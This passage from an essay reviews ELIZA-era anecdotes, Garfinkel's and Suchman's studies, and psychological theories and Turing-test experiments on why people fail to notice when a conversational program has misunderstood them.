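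The conversation went through several versions. Berry and Ciston found hand-edited records in the MIT archive, and a printout dated 22 March 1965 in which the user answers the program's sympathy with "He's right. I am unhappy." In that version she hopes to get along with her father, and her mother does not come up. In another version, published in a 1965 magazine article and in a Project MAC report, she also says "he's right", and says she needs some help, "that much is clear". The familiar wording, "It's true" and "that much seems certain", dates from 1966. Weizenbaum kept it afterwards, but he changed what he called her, from a "young lady" in the project report to a "user" in the 1966 and 1967 papers and a "patient" in the book.

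The edit from "He's right" to "It's true" is small, but it changes the reply to the one line where DOCTOR misread her and presented her boyfriend's opinion as fact. "He's right" answers the boyfriend's claim, so it treats the opinion as his again without complaining about the program's mistake. "It's true" could be a reply to the boyfriend or to the program, and it makes the exchange read more smoothly. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether a real user typed either phrase. But it is a reason not to treat the published conversation as a record of how a person reacted to a misreading. The rerun of the recovered code supports only the program's half of the conversation.

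### Instructions to play a patient

According to the 1967 paper, subjects also had to get into "a role-playing frame of mind" before their first session with DOCTOR. They were to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were really talking to one, and "under no circumstances" step out of the role. Even then, Weizenbaum admitted, some of the replies were "not very spectacular". When a subject stepped out of the role, the replies got worse remarkably quickly.

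He thought this was true to life, because conversations between people also fail when one of them is wrong about what the other is assuming. But the instruction to type as if to a psychiatrist makes these sessions hard to use as evidence. A subject who types about loneliness or a difficult father, or who answers "TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY" with a paragraph about a sister, may trust the machine or may just be following the instruction. An observer would see the same thing whether or not the subject believed the program understood.

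The instruction also ruled out most of the ways in which a curious person would test a program. Someone who must stay a patient can't ask DOCTOR to name the capital of France, or type nonsense to see what happens. (It did leave room for corrections. Patients tell their therapists "that's not what I meant" often enough, so a record of how often DOCTOR's subjects did so would have been very useful.)

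Weizenbaum's 1966 paper reports that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. The remark is difficult to weigh because he didn't say how many subjects he meant or what they had been told beforehand. It is also unclear whether his secretary received the role-playing instruction or simply sat down and typed.

In the vice president's story, at least, nobody had asked the user to pretend. The Computer History Museum (2024) holds a typed account that presents it as a true story told by Daniel Bobrow, a computer scientist at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman. At about nine one Saturday morning, a vice president who sold the company's computing service came in hoping to use a machine for a demonstration. He found a note on the terminal with instructions to type all messages there and end each one with a period. A programmer had just got a version of DOCTOR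 working in the programming language Lisp and had left the note for anyone who wanted to try it. The vice president thought Bobrow was writing the replies.

The account describes this as one of the first times a computer passed Turing's test, which is generous to the program. A person who expects a colleague at the other end of the line, and has a note that seems to confirm it, has little reason to suspect otherwise. If the retellings are right that he ended up typing "This is ridiculous", he had noticed that the replies were bad but blamed his colleague instead of the program. A user can notice that an answer doesn't fit without working out why.

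### People who saw through it, or played along

Many people were not fooled. Weizenbaum's daughters tried to break the program. Sharon Weizenbaum, quoted in Invention & Technology, recalled that they wanted it to say "THAT DOES NOT COMPUTE", like the robot in the television series *Lost in Space*. It never did, and she found it "a little creepy" that it kept turning everything back on them. They didn't need to see it fail to know it was a program, but they couldn't make it fail obviously because it almost always had a reply ready.

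*Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* includes recollections from Jeff Barnett, a programmer who worked with a copy of ELIZA at another research site in the 1960s. A colleague once invited a married couple, both psychology professors, to see DOCTOR. They laughed and kept calling it perfect, and Barnett nearly lost his composure before one of them managed to explain that it was perfect for showing students how *not* to do this kind of therapy. Barnett's group kept ELIZA running partly to amuse the partners who dropped in during late-night work.

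Other professionals were more impressed. After *Playboy* ran an article about the program, so many therapists telephoned Barnett's group offering to improve it that the group prepared a stock letter to put them off. In a 1972 interview quoted by Berry and Ciston, Weizenbaum complained that most of the psychiatrists who approached him were "instant converts" who wanted him to develop ELIZA for their work. Both accounts concern outsiders judging a program's promise, which is close to what Hofstadter had in mind when he criticized writing about AI. They are weak evidence of how people respond during a conversation with a program. Nobody counted the therapists who read the article and weren't interested, so we also don't know how common the enthusiasm was.

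Turkle noticed that some users protected the conversation by avoiding questions they thought would confuse the program. To do that, they needed a fair idea of what it couldn't handle, so they can't have been badly fooled, at least about its limits. A session may therefore run smoothly and without complaints because the user has learned to prevent the program's mistakes, not because the user has missed them.

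Wardrip-Fruin treats sessions with ELIZA as play. A player can enjoy both keeping the illusion going and finding the place where it breaks. On this account, a user who plays along is no more deluded than someone absorbed in a novel. The account fits the computer laboratory much better than it fits an office. People who want a train time are not playing, so it can't explain why they would miss a wrong answer.

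### The hospital study

Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton, of a psychiatric research laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, were the first researchers to run organized experiments in which people used ELIZA. They published their work in 1967, having used Weizenbaum's own program with a slightly different script, YapYap.

They wanted such a program mainly to study communication, not to find out whether people could be fooled. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* quotes their reasons. In an ordinary conversation both people change as they go, so a researcher who wants to know why one of them spoke as they did has to account for everything the other did too. A program answers everyone by the same fixed rules, which holds one side of the conversation steady so that the researcher can study the other. The three found it a nuisance that plausible replies started arguments over the computer's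 "alleged intelligence", which they thought distracted from this use.

Printouts of their subjects' sessions survive among Garfinkel's papers. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, they are the only known conversations between real people and the original program. The researchers who found them also had the YapYap script, and running it reproduced the program's side of the conversations exactly. The printouts are therefore better evidence than the famous dialogue, since the typists were real subjects and nobody seems to have polished the text.

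Berry and Ciston reproduce a few lines of a conversation that McGuire and colleagues published. A subject types that they have been very depressed, and the program asks to hear more "about these feelings". The subject replies, "They usually start whenever I go to work". The program responds, "Could you elaborate a little bit", and the subject begins, "Well, it just happens that".

The subject's "They" refers to "feelings", a word the program introduced. The subject had typed only that they had been depressed, but took over the program's word and built the next sentence on it. People do this with each other all the time, and it is one of the ways a conversation comes to feel shared. Here only the subject was doing it. Neither of the program's two lines could have been wrong about anything, since both only asked for more. The excerpt therefore shows how a person joins the replies together,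 but it contains no misreading for the subject to catch.

Shrager, who wrote *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, believes that research of this kind was ELIZA's real purpose. On this view, Weizenbaum meant to build an instrument for studying how people interpret a machine, but the world mistook it for an attempt at a thinking program. Berry and colleagues similarly describe ELIZA as a platform that is popularly remembered as only a simple therapist. The 1966 paper's title ("for the study of natural language communication"), its list of proposed experiments and the unpublished outline in the archive all support Shrager's view. Shrager also suspects that Weizenbaum had already watched people talk intimately to ELIZA when he wrote the paper, because he remarks in the introduction that few programs were in greater need of explanation.

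If that is right, the anecdotes were preliminary observations for a line of research that hardly anybody carried out. Weizenbaum's collaborators mostly took ELIZA into education instead. Shrager also argues that users can fall for the illusion without making any abnormal error. People interpret everything they meet, often get it wrong, and usually correct the mistake easily. This is a fair reply to the charge of "delusional thinking". But people need some sign that they are wrong, such as a puzzled face or an answer that doesn't follow, and Weizenbaum had built DOCTOR to give as few of those signs as possible.

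### Garfinkel makes trouble

Before he studied ELIZA, Garfinkel had found that students made sensible advice out of random yeses and noes, which convinced him that people can make sense of almost any answer. In a 1966 grant proposal, which Eisenmann and colleagues found in his archive, he observed that designers of conversational programs all seemed to judge success by whether the user found the exchange reasonable, plausible or credible. He wanted to know how users decided that. ELIZA was useful because the researcher could look up the rules behind each reply while the user could not. He listed conditions an investigator might vary, including the instructions to the user, whether the user believed the partner was a person or a machine, and how the text appeared on the screen or page.

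This was a good plan for a controlled experiment, but he didn't carry it out. The surviving material from 1967 to 1969 consists of recorded discussions, printouts and notes.

Garfinkel spent 1967 and 1968 at Harvard, where he met regularly with the hospital group. In a recording of a meeting on 25 March 1968, he agrees with Weizenbaum that the program holds no mysteries, because you can state exactly what it does to any text. But he thought the code alone didn't explain enough, because ELIZA supplied only "one half" of each exchange. To understand what it was doing, he thought, you also needed "the other violinist", the person who took its line as an answer to something.

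In 1969, back at the University of California, Los Angeles, Garfinkel and a student, William Korn, worked on a similar program called LYRIC, which was designed to teach physics and mathematics. They wrote conversational scripts for it, then deliberately tried to cause trouble in the conversations. Records of fifteen runs survive. The work probably stopped because the money ran out.

In the run that Eisenmann and colleagues print in full, Garfinkel types very little. After a cheerful greeting, LYRIC prompts him to say what is on his mind, and he types "Uh" followed by a row of dots. The program prompts him to elaborate. He types "I" and another "Uh", and it prompts him to say more about himself. When he types "Well" and more dots, it replies, "I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY. TELL ME MORE." He types that he is trying to think what to tell it and needs another minute, and it prompts him to say what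 he thinks about it. It replies to "Um" with "HAVE YOU ALWAYS FELT THAT WAY" and to a typed pause with "YES THAT'S TRUE BUT I'M STILL A LITTLE UNCLEAR". Finally, he types that he knows what he wants to say and pauses again. The program prints that its opinion isn't important, followed by "MACHINE DOWN".

This exchange is a clear example of a program that always answers. A human listener who heard "uh… well… um" would wait. LYRIC had no way to recognize hesitation, so it gave each one a normal reply, including a claim of perfect understanding when there was nothing yet to understand. It then went straight to what looks like a crash, without first asking whether he was still thinking.

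Korn tried other scripts. One of them, GABBER, answered "Your what?" whenever the user typed "my". Korn meant it as a joke, because it would be a ridiculous reply to someone having problems with their mother. The reply looks like a clarifying question, but the user has already supplied the answer. Two other scripts picked replies at random, as Garfinkel's counsellors had, so nobody could predict them from the input. In another run, Korn typed the words of a Beatles song into LYRIC until it printed an apology and a message that it must return control to its supervisor.

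Garfinkel and Korn were the users in these runs, knew how the program worked, and were trying to make it fail. The printouts are therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary person would have made of "I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY", though they are good evidence about the program. Eisenmann and colleagues conclude that users found the exchange meaningful because they did their usual work of making sense of it, but they base this conclusion more on Garfinkel's earlier experiments with people than on the LYRIC printouts.

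On a printout from February 1969, Garfinkel distinguished a finished transcript, which he called a "docile text", from the conversation as someone meets it for the first time, line by line. The distinction applies to all the evidence in this section. Readers of a transcript can go back, compare lines and spot where a reply missed the point, while the person at the keyboard had to answer the latest line without knowing what would come next. A misreading that seems glaring on the page may therefore have been easy to miss at the time. Readers may also be impressed by a connection, like the one between the bullies and the boyfriend, that the typist passed over without interest.

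### The photocopier

In the 1980s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, recorded people using a photocopier with a computerized help system. Users described the copying job they wanted to do, and the system showed them instructions on a screen, one step at a time. It tracked their progress only through the few actions the machine could detect, such as pressing a button or moving a cover. It could not detect users arguing in front of it about what an instruction meant.

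The people in Suchman's recordings didn't take the photocopier for a person, but, as Eisenmann and colleagues point out, they treated the gaps between its actions and instructions as meaningful. A gap in conversation often does mean something, for instance that the other person hasn't followed you, but a photocopier may pause only because it is moving paper.

Suchman described two ways this went wrong. In a *false alarm*, users think they have made a mistake when the machine has detected no error. Suppose someone is copying a book. After the first page, the screen again shows the instruction to place the book on the glass. The designer meant "now do the next page", but the user may well read it as "that didn't work, try again", because between people a repeated request usually means the first attempt failed.

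The *garden path* is the reverse, and it is more relevant to hidden misreadings. Here the users have made a mistake, but the machine registers their action as the correct step and shows the next instruction, which they take as confirmation that they were right. For example, two people might misunderstand a question at the start and set up the wrong kind of copies. Every later instruction fits the job the machine is doing, and every button they press is valid, so they may find out only when they look at the paper in the tray.

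The garden path combines misinterpretation with silent failure, because the system acts on a meaning the users never intended and nobody notices. Yet the copier had no therapist's manner and didn't repeat the users' own words. Its instructions were proper English sentences, so fluency wasn't entirely absent, but users were reassured because a next step appeared at all. A green light would probably have reassured them just as much. Of these early cases, the photocopier gives the best reason to suspect that a system that always answers can hide a misreading without much help from its wording.

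Suchman could identify the exact step at which a user's understanding diverged from what the machine was doing, because the recordings captured both what people did and what they told each other they were doing. The secretary story has no comparable record. But recordings made around one machine can't show how often users end up on a garden path. They also can't show how much the wording contributed, since that would have required a second copier with the same sensors and different sentences on its screen.

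## Theories of why people read understanding into replies

Suchman's photocopier users took each new instruction as a sign that they were on the right track. At least five theories could explain this, and they disagree about whether the wording matters at all. Philosophers, sociologists, psychologists and engineers developed them, mostly long before chatbots were common. None was meant to explain why people fail to notice that a machine has misunderstood them, so each theory's prediction about that has to be inferred from the mechanism it proposes.

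### Making sense of whatever arrives

An answer can seem meaningful even if it is poorly worded or isn't a response to the question. The best evidence is Garfinkel's experiment with random advice, which he described in detail in a paper for a 1959 congress. The full text appeared decades later as *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019).

Ten undergraduates took part in what they believed was psychiatric research into new ways of giving advice. Each student described a personal problem over an intercom to a "counselor" in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After a standard pause, the counselor replied "My answer is yes" or "My answer is no". The student then unplugged the line, recorded comments in private, and plugged it back in for the next question. The counselor was actually an experimenter following a fixed list, half yes and half no, drawn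 from a table of random numbers. Students who asked the same number of questions got the same answers in the same order.

All ten easily got through the session and summed up the advice afterwards. One, who was Jewish, asked whether he should keep dating a girl who was not, and the answer was no. Two questions later he asked whether he should still date her if his father gave permission but plainly disliked the idea, and the answer was yes. He was surprised, and decided that the counselor might not know what his father was like.

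Later the student asked whether the couple should tell their future children about the religious difference or just bring them up in a new religion. The counselor replied, "My answer is no." That doesn't answer an either-or question, but the student said he more or less agreed, and added, "I think they should be told". He had chosen one of the two options and took the "no" as support for it. If a real counselor had misunderstood him then, he would not have noticed.

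Another student, who was struggling with physics, asked early on whether he could get a degree in it, and the counselor said yes. The counselor later said no when he asked whether he could develop good enough study habits, and no again when he repeated the question about the degree. The change of answer seemed to follow from the one about study habits, and he concluded that it would be "rather foolish" to keep working towards any degree.

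Garfinkel called this process the documentary method of interpretation, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. People treat each remark as a "document", or evidence, of an underlying pattern, in this case the counselor's opinion of the problem. They then use the pattern to interpret the next remark. Because they can adjust their reading of either one to fit the other, they can make almost any remark fit. Students waited for later answers to clear up earlier ones, reinterpreted their own questions, and blamed their own phrasing when an answer seemed odd.

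If people's own sense-making hides a machine's misreadings, any reply of the expected kind will hide them, however carelessly worded, even a bare yes or no with no fluency at all. The reply must still fit the question. Either word fits a yes-or-no question, but an error tone would not. On this explanation, what matters most is that the machine always answers, and neither fluency nor learned generalization is needed.

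The main objection to the sense-making theory is that it explains too much. If people could make sense of anything, nobody would catch a mistake, yet ELIZA's sympathy for someone who had just denied being depressed would surely have drawn an objection. Even some of the ten students suspected a trick, though they were reluctant to act on the suspicion. It faded when the answers made good sense, especially when they agreed with what the student already wanted to do. So sense-making has a limit, which the theory leaves undefined.

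Garfinkel's experiment doesn't show where the limit is either. He called it a demonstration, and it had no comparison group, such as students who knew that the answers were random or students who got real advice. The ten students also believed that a person was listening and would answer as well as he could, which is a good reason to look hard for sense in his answers.

### Assuming the reply is relevant

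The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a more specific mechanism in his 1967 Harvard lectures, part of which was published as *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975). He thought people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point, which he called the Cooperative Principle. Its maxims are to give as much information as the other person needs, not to say what you believe is false or have no evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear.

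In one of Grice's examples, a driver beside a stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be irrelevant if the garage were shut or had nothing to sell, so the driver concludes that the passer-by thinks it is open and has petrol. Grice calls this unstated meaning an implicature. The hearer has no reason to think the speaker isn't cooperating, and the speaker couldn't be cooperating unless he also believed something he hasn't said. The speaker knows the hearer can work this out, so the hearer concludes that he means the unstated part too.

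According to Davies (2000), when a remark doesn't seem to fit, hearers assume it has an appropriate meaning for them to infer, rather than taking it for nonsense.

The frozen chicken stock example shows how this could hide a misreading. The person was asking about the tub in the freezer, so "three to four days" would be useless to them unless it covered frozen stock, and they conclude that it does. The chatbot's reply didn't mention the freezer. The person inferred it, just as the driver inferred that the garage was open. Abbaschian brings in relevance theory, a later development of Grice's work, which holds that a listener accepts the first interpretation that seems relevant enough. If that is right, the person has no reason to look for a second meaning once "my stock" fits.

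If people supply the missing details of a reply themselves, a curt "3-4 days" should hide the mistake as well as a graceful paragraph would, and perhaps better. Adding "in the refrigerator" should expose it, because the person can no longer fill in that detail. On this account, a system can reveal its misreadings by including its interpretation in the answer, as Weizenbaum's calculating program did when it asked whether a ball was a sphere.

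Grice supported the theory with worked examples, not experiments. He thought it was a well-recognized fact that people behave this way. He also wanted to show that this behavior was reasonable, but wasn't sure he could.

This theory is hard to apply to machines. The driver's inference depends on the passer-by understanding that a stranded car needs petrol and wanting to help. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, points out that ELIZA could not recognise what anyone intended to communicate and did not expect people to follow maxims. Users who knew it was a program should have seen that the reasoning didn't apply. If they made such inferences anyway, they probably did so from habit, and then habit is what explains why they read understanding into its replies.

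Assuming that a machine's replies are cooperative is less foolish with recent chatbots. Bonard gave ChatGPT-3.5 an exchange in which someone asks whether Joe brought beer to a party and gets the answer "He forgot his wallet". The model correctly explained that Joe probably hadn't brought any. Someone who has seen a chatbot handle such hints has some grounds for treating its replies as cooperative, but will be misled when it misreads a question. Grice noted that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim of conversation is "liable to mislead", and a chatbot's silent misreading has the same effect without anyone intending it.

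### Social habit

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford found that people apply social rules to computers they know to be machines. The idea became known as "Computers Are Social Actors", or CASA. Nass and Byron Reeves argued that the brain evolved to react to social cues automatically, whatever produces them, because for nearly all of human history only living creatures showed rich social behaviour. They distinguished this reaction from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief that a thing has human qualities. A person could therefore sincerely deny that a computer has feelings and still be polite to it.

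*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the best-known experiment, a 1994 test of whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students 20 facts about American life, tested them, marked the test and praised its own teaching with lines like "this computer performed extremely well". The researchers kept the program as impersonal as they could, with no voice, no face and no use of the word "I". The students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine gave it 5.6 out of 10 on average, against 4.5 from those who had moved. People also judge each other more kindly face to face than when talking to a third party. These students used computers daily and many could program, so ignorance about computers is an unlikely explanation.

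According to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review that covers research on animated conversational helpers, people like computers that flatter them, prefer computers that praise other computers to ones that praise themselves, and cooperate more with a machine on their own colour team.

The theory mostly predicts that users will stay silent about misreadings. Someone who notices that a chatbot has answered the wrong question may let it pass, as they would with an acquaintance, and a researcher reading the log would see nothing wrong. The 1994 design suggests a way to test this. If the theory is right, users should report more misreadings in a separate questionnaire than they complained of to the chatbot. It is much less clear how polite habits would stop anyone from noticing a mistake.

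The more serious problem is that the politeness result may no longer hold. Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, following the original scripts, and both groups gave the computer 5.7. The original comparison had only ten people in each group. Heyselaar concludes that people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is new, but also notes that participants who are used to everything being networked may have assumed that the first computer could read what they typed on the second, and so been polite on both. *The CASA theory* is right about desktop computers as far as the evidence goes, but it doesn't settle what happens with chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, predicts that the social effect will hold for them, since they are still fairly new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. For now,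 this is a reasonable guess.

Abbaschian reports that people are less ready to correct a partner they know to be artificial. This finding also counts against the theory. If people applied the rules of human conversation to machines unchanged, they should correct machines as often as they correct people.

### Ease of reading

Psychologists use the word "fluency" to mean processing fluency, which is how easily a reader takes something in. This differs from fluent wording, since a clumsy sentence in large black letters may be easier to take in than an elegant one in pale yellow type.

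Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often than chance. Since the colour of the type has no bearing on whether a statement is true, the students had apparently mistaken ease of reading for a sign of truth.

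Other researchers have since found the effect with high-contrast text in general, but it is small. Colour made a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, whereas repeating a statement raises its apparent truth by about 0.49, according to 70 pooled studies. People can also unlearn the effect. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015), participants learned to associate easy processing with falseness, and training reversed the usual link more easily when it used colour contrast than when it used repetition. People who have often caught a chatbot in well-presented mistakes might learn the same association.

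If ease of reading hides misreadings, making a reply harder to read should expose some of them. The 1999 result suggests it wouldn't expose many, because hard-to-read statements lost only a small advantage in being believed, and readers didn't go as far as disbelieving them.

A more basic objection is that truth is the wrong thing to measure. "Three to four days" is true of chicken stock in a refrigerator. The person with stock in the freezer could correctly judge the statement true and still throw away good stock, because the reply answers a different question. Nobody in the experiment had asked a question, so no reply could answer the wrong one.

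### Skill with language and skill at thinking

The popular version of the fluency explanation is that people take good language as a sign of a mind because, until recently, only thinkers produced it. This version doesn't depend on legibility. *LLMorphism*, which makes this argument, borrows a distinction between formal linguistic competence and functional competence. Formal competence is the ability to produce grammatical, coherent text that suits its immediate context. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and a grasp of the situation. People who have one usually have the other, so a listener who hears formal competence assumes functional competence too.

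This explanation does predict that rough wording will expose misreadings. Someone who saw a reply full of grammatical errors would suspect that the system had also misunderstood the question, and would check. It also predicts that people will be most easily misled by systems whose formal skill is furthest ahead of their functional skill, and that they will not notice the gap, since they see only the sentences.

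The trouble is that people don't reason this way very consistently. Most of us have met someone who speaks a second language badly and understands everything, and someone who talks beautifully and never listens. The argument is also about belief in a mind, which a person doesn't need in order to miss a mistake. And it leaves out Garfinkel's students, who credited the counselor with insight on the strength of one word at a time. (They did believe the counselor was human, so they had already granted the mind that fluent language is supposed to suggest.)

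### Trust that accuracy has earned

The remaining explanation comes from research on automation. People tend to check a usually reliable system less, which researchers call complacency. The usual reference is a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. Complacency does not depend on conversation. Checking takes time, and after fifty checks that found nothing, it is sensible enough to skip the next one.

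Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a poor system misreads one request in ten. Its users know this, so they check half of its answers and catch every misreading among them. In a thousand requests, they miss 50 of the 100 misreadings. Now suppose a better system misreads one request in a hundred, and its users have relaxed and check only one answer in ten. In a thousand requests, they miss 9 of the 10 misreadings. The better system does much less harm, but its users miss 90% of its misreadings, compared with 50% for the poor one.

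Learned generalization could reduce misunderstandings while making the remaining ones harder to notice, because accurate answers earn users' trust. If that trust is the cause, accuracy should hide misreadings however plain the wording, and they should be as hard to notice in a system that prints only numbers as in one that chats.

There is reasonable evidence that people over-rely on automated advice. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants doing a word-association task relied on an algorithm's suggestions more than was good for their results. It also reports that people facing uncertain tasks do this even when they know the algorithm sometimes makes mistakes. Abbaschian mentions similar deference to algorithmic output among officials. But over-reliance alone doesn't show that people learned to trust a system from its record. To show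 that, a study would have to change the system's record and measure whether people then checked its output less.

The strongest objection is that users often can't tell whether the chatbot's record is good. The person who threw away the stock never finds out that it was fine, and counts the chatbot's answer as one more success. Bertina and Shakeri describe research that treats algorithmic advice as a credence good, economists' term for something whose quality the buyer can't directly observe, such as a car repair. People then judge by what they can see, including professional design, a confident tone and fluent language. So some of the trust that looks earned may rest on the wording.

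Earned trust also can't explain a first meeting. Weizenbaum's secretary, Garfinkel's students and the vice president had no record to go on.

### Comparing the predictions

| Explanation | What keeps a misreading hidden | Effect of roughening the wording | What should expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | Any reply that fits the slot | Little | Flat contradiction, or no reply |
| Cooperative conversation | A reply the user can take as relevant | Little, if the meaning stays clear | A reply that includes its interpretation |
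| Social habit | Politeness towards the system | Little | Asking the user elsewhere |
| Processing fluency | Text that is easy to read | A few more noticed, if it is harder to read | Text that is hard to read |
| Language taken for thought | Well-formed sentences | More noticed | Clumsy sentences |
| Earned trust | A record of right answers | None, once the record is established | Mistakes the user finds out about |

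Polished wording directly helps hide mistakes in only two of these theories, processing fluency and the confusion of language with thought. In processing fluency, wording matters only insofar as it affects how easy a reply is to read. The sense-making and cooperative conversation theories depend mostly on people getting a reply at all, which a machine that always answers guarantees. Earned trust depends on accuracy, which a calculator gets from rules and a chatbot that takes questions on any subject gets largely from learned generalization.

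Several of these theories could easily apply to the same person at once. Someone might trust a chatbot because it was right all week, assume its answer is relevant because answers usually are, and say nothing when a detail looks odd. An experiment that changed the wording for a single session would miss the effect of the week's correct answers, since that trust takes time to build.

Roughening the wording also makes a reply harder to read and less competent-looking, and may make it ambiguous, so if people caught more of the machine's misreadings, it wouldn't be obvious why. Reber and Schwarz's colours could partly solve this problem. An experimenter could show some people a polished misreading in pale yellow and others a clumsy one in dark blue, and see which group is more likely to ask what went wrong.

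## Controlled experiments: Turing tests, wording, labels and track record

Researchers have tested parts of these theories by changing one thing about a reply, such as its length or the name attached to it, while keeping the rest the same. Most of these experiments measure whether people mistake a program for a human or believe a false claim. Hardly any measure whether people notice that a program has misunderstood them, so the results are only indirect evidence on that question.

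### ELIZA as a contestant

A Turing test needs a weak contestant as well as a strong one, to check that the judges are paying attention. If judges mistake a chatbot for a person in 40% of their conversations, the chatbot may be convincing or the judges may be bored. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players recognized bots only 60% of the time, but the game included no program that an attentive player was bound to spot. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who began this work at UC San Diego, used ELIZA as the weak contestant in a series of tests.

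Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, set up a public website where each judge talked to a single partner for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was human. They analysed 4,730 games. Judges took ELIZA for a person in 22% of its games. They took GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, for a person in 20% of games with its best set of instructions, and GPT-4 in 50%. They correctly identified real people as human 66% of the time, so they mistook them for machines in about a third of games.

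The evidence that ELIZA beat GPT-3.5 is fairly weak. It comes from samples of 171 and 79 games, and among people playing their first game the order was reversed, with GPT-3.5 scoring 26% and ELIZA 15%, though on even fewer games. The safe conclusion is that the two did about equally badly.

GPT-4's score ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt, the text that told it how to behave. The highest-scoring prompt described someone young and a bit sassy who types in lowercase, spells badly and doesn't know much. Jones and Bergen also compared three pairs of prompts that differed only in how many spelling and grammar mistakes they asked for. The prompt that asked for more mistakes scored higher in every pair, for example 50% against 35%, although one of the prompts was used in only 16 games.

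In the second test, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, assigned 500 paid participants at random to be a human contestant or to judge one contestant each. GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and people 67%. Both language models had the same persona, and the difference between them was not significant, though GPT-4 was the more capable model. (GPT-3.5 had scored 14% with nearly the same prompt a year earlier, on 28 games and with a different crowd of judges, so these percentages can move a lot for reasons unrelated to the machine.)

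The third test is harder for the machine because the judge talks to a human and a program side by side and has to pick the human. Jones and Bergen (2026) report 1,023 five-minute games among 284 people, some undergraduates and the rest paid online participants, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The results first appeared in 2025 under the title *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. A program that judges can't tell from a person should be picked as the human in half its games.

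| Program | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

GPT-4.5's score in a three-party Turing test doubled when the prompt told it to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. With that persona, judges picked it as the human over the real person in nearly three out of four games. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, a program that turns "my" into "your". *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed a three-party test in Finnish, though only 36 people completed it.

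### What the judges were looking for

Judges in the three-party test seldom behaved as Turing imagined, making small talk in 61% of games and probing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts most often concerned style, such as a typo, followed by the flow of the conversation. Many wrote something like "can just tell". In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making the mistakes a person would make, not by displaying knowledge.

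Judges who chose ELIZA as the human gave odder reasons. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude," and another chose it because "they were sarcastic". In the 2023 test, some judges thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model. Jones and Bergen add that ELIZA lacks the wordiness and helpfulness typical of chatbots, and that it avoids factual errors because it makes almost no factual claims.

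These results are some evidence against the theory that people mistake skill with language for skill at thinking. If judges took polished sentences as a sign of a mind, and a mind as a sign of a human, GPT-4o should have beaten ELIZA easily, and adding spelling mistakes should have made a chatbot seem less human. But the judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine and that machines now write well, so they took good prose as evidence of a chatbot. The theory may still hold for people who credit a chatbot with understanding without thinking it is human, because a Turing test doesn't measure that.

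The winning persona was less grammatical than the default but sounded more natural for a stranger in a chat window, even though good grammar and natural wording usually go together.

A program can pass as human even when a judge notices that it isn't following the conversation. Suppose a judge asks what the other party had for lunch and gets the reply "Why do you ask". One judge will see a machine dodging the question, and another will see a person being difficult. The second judge has noticed that the reply doesn't answer the question, and that is what persuaded them. They made sense of it by imagining a motive, much as Garfinkel's students did with random advice. ELIZA's 23% therefore doesn't measure how well it hid its misreadings.

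Most judges counted ELIZA's bad replies against it. In the 2024 test, those who called it a machine mainly cited unnatural responses and a lack of awareness of the context. However, these judges were trying to spot a machine, unlike someone who only wants a train time.

### More time, and a second look

Weizenbaum thought users would excuse strange replies for a while, then give up on the program after making too many excuses. Jones and Bergen's replication of the three-party test allows a rough check of this. Its 205 new participants talked for a full fifteen minutes and could not stop early. Judges chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. ELIZA had scored 27% among comparable paid participants in the five-minute test. The drop is in the direction Weizenbaum predicted, but with 73 games in one group and 95 in the other, it could be chance.

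Among the five-minute games, however, judges were somewhat less accurate about ELIZA in those that ran longer. This is probably because judges could end a game whenever they liked, and those who saw through ELIZA at once had no reason to continue.

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, reused 557 pairs of these conversations and asked language models which of the two involved only humans. Two of the best models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the ELIZA conversation every time. Across all the programs, the human judges had been right in 55% of the same games. The text therefore contained clues. But the models had a much easier job, because they read finished conversations while the judges had to conduct two at once under a time limit. The models may also have seen ELIZA's stock phrases in training.

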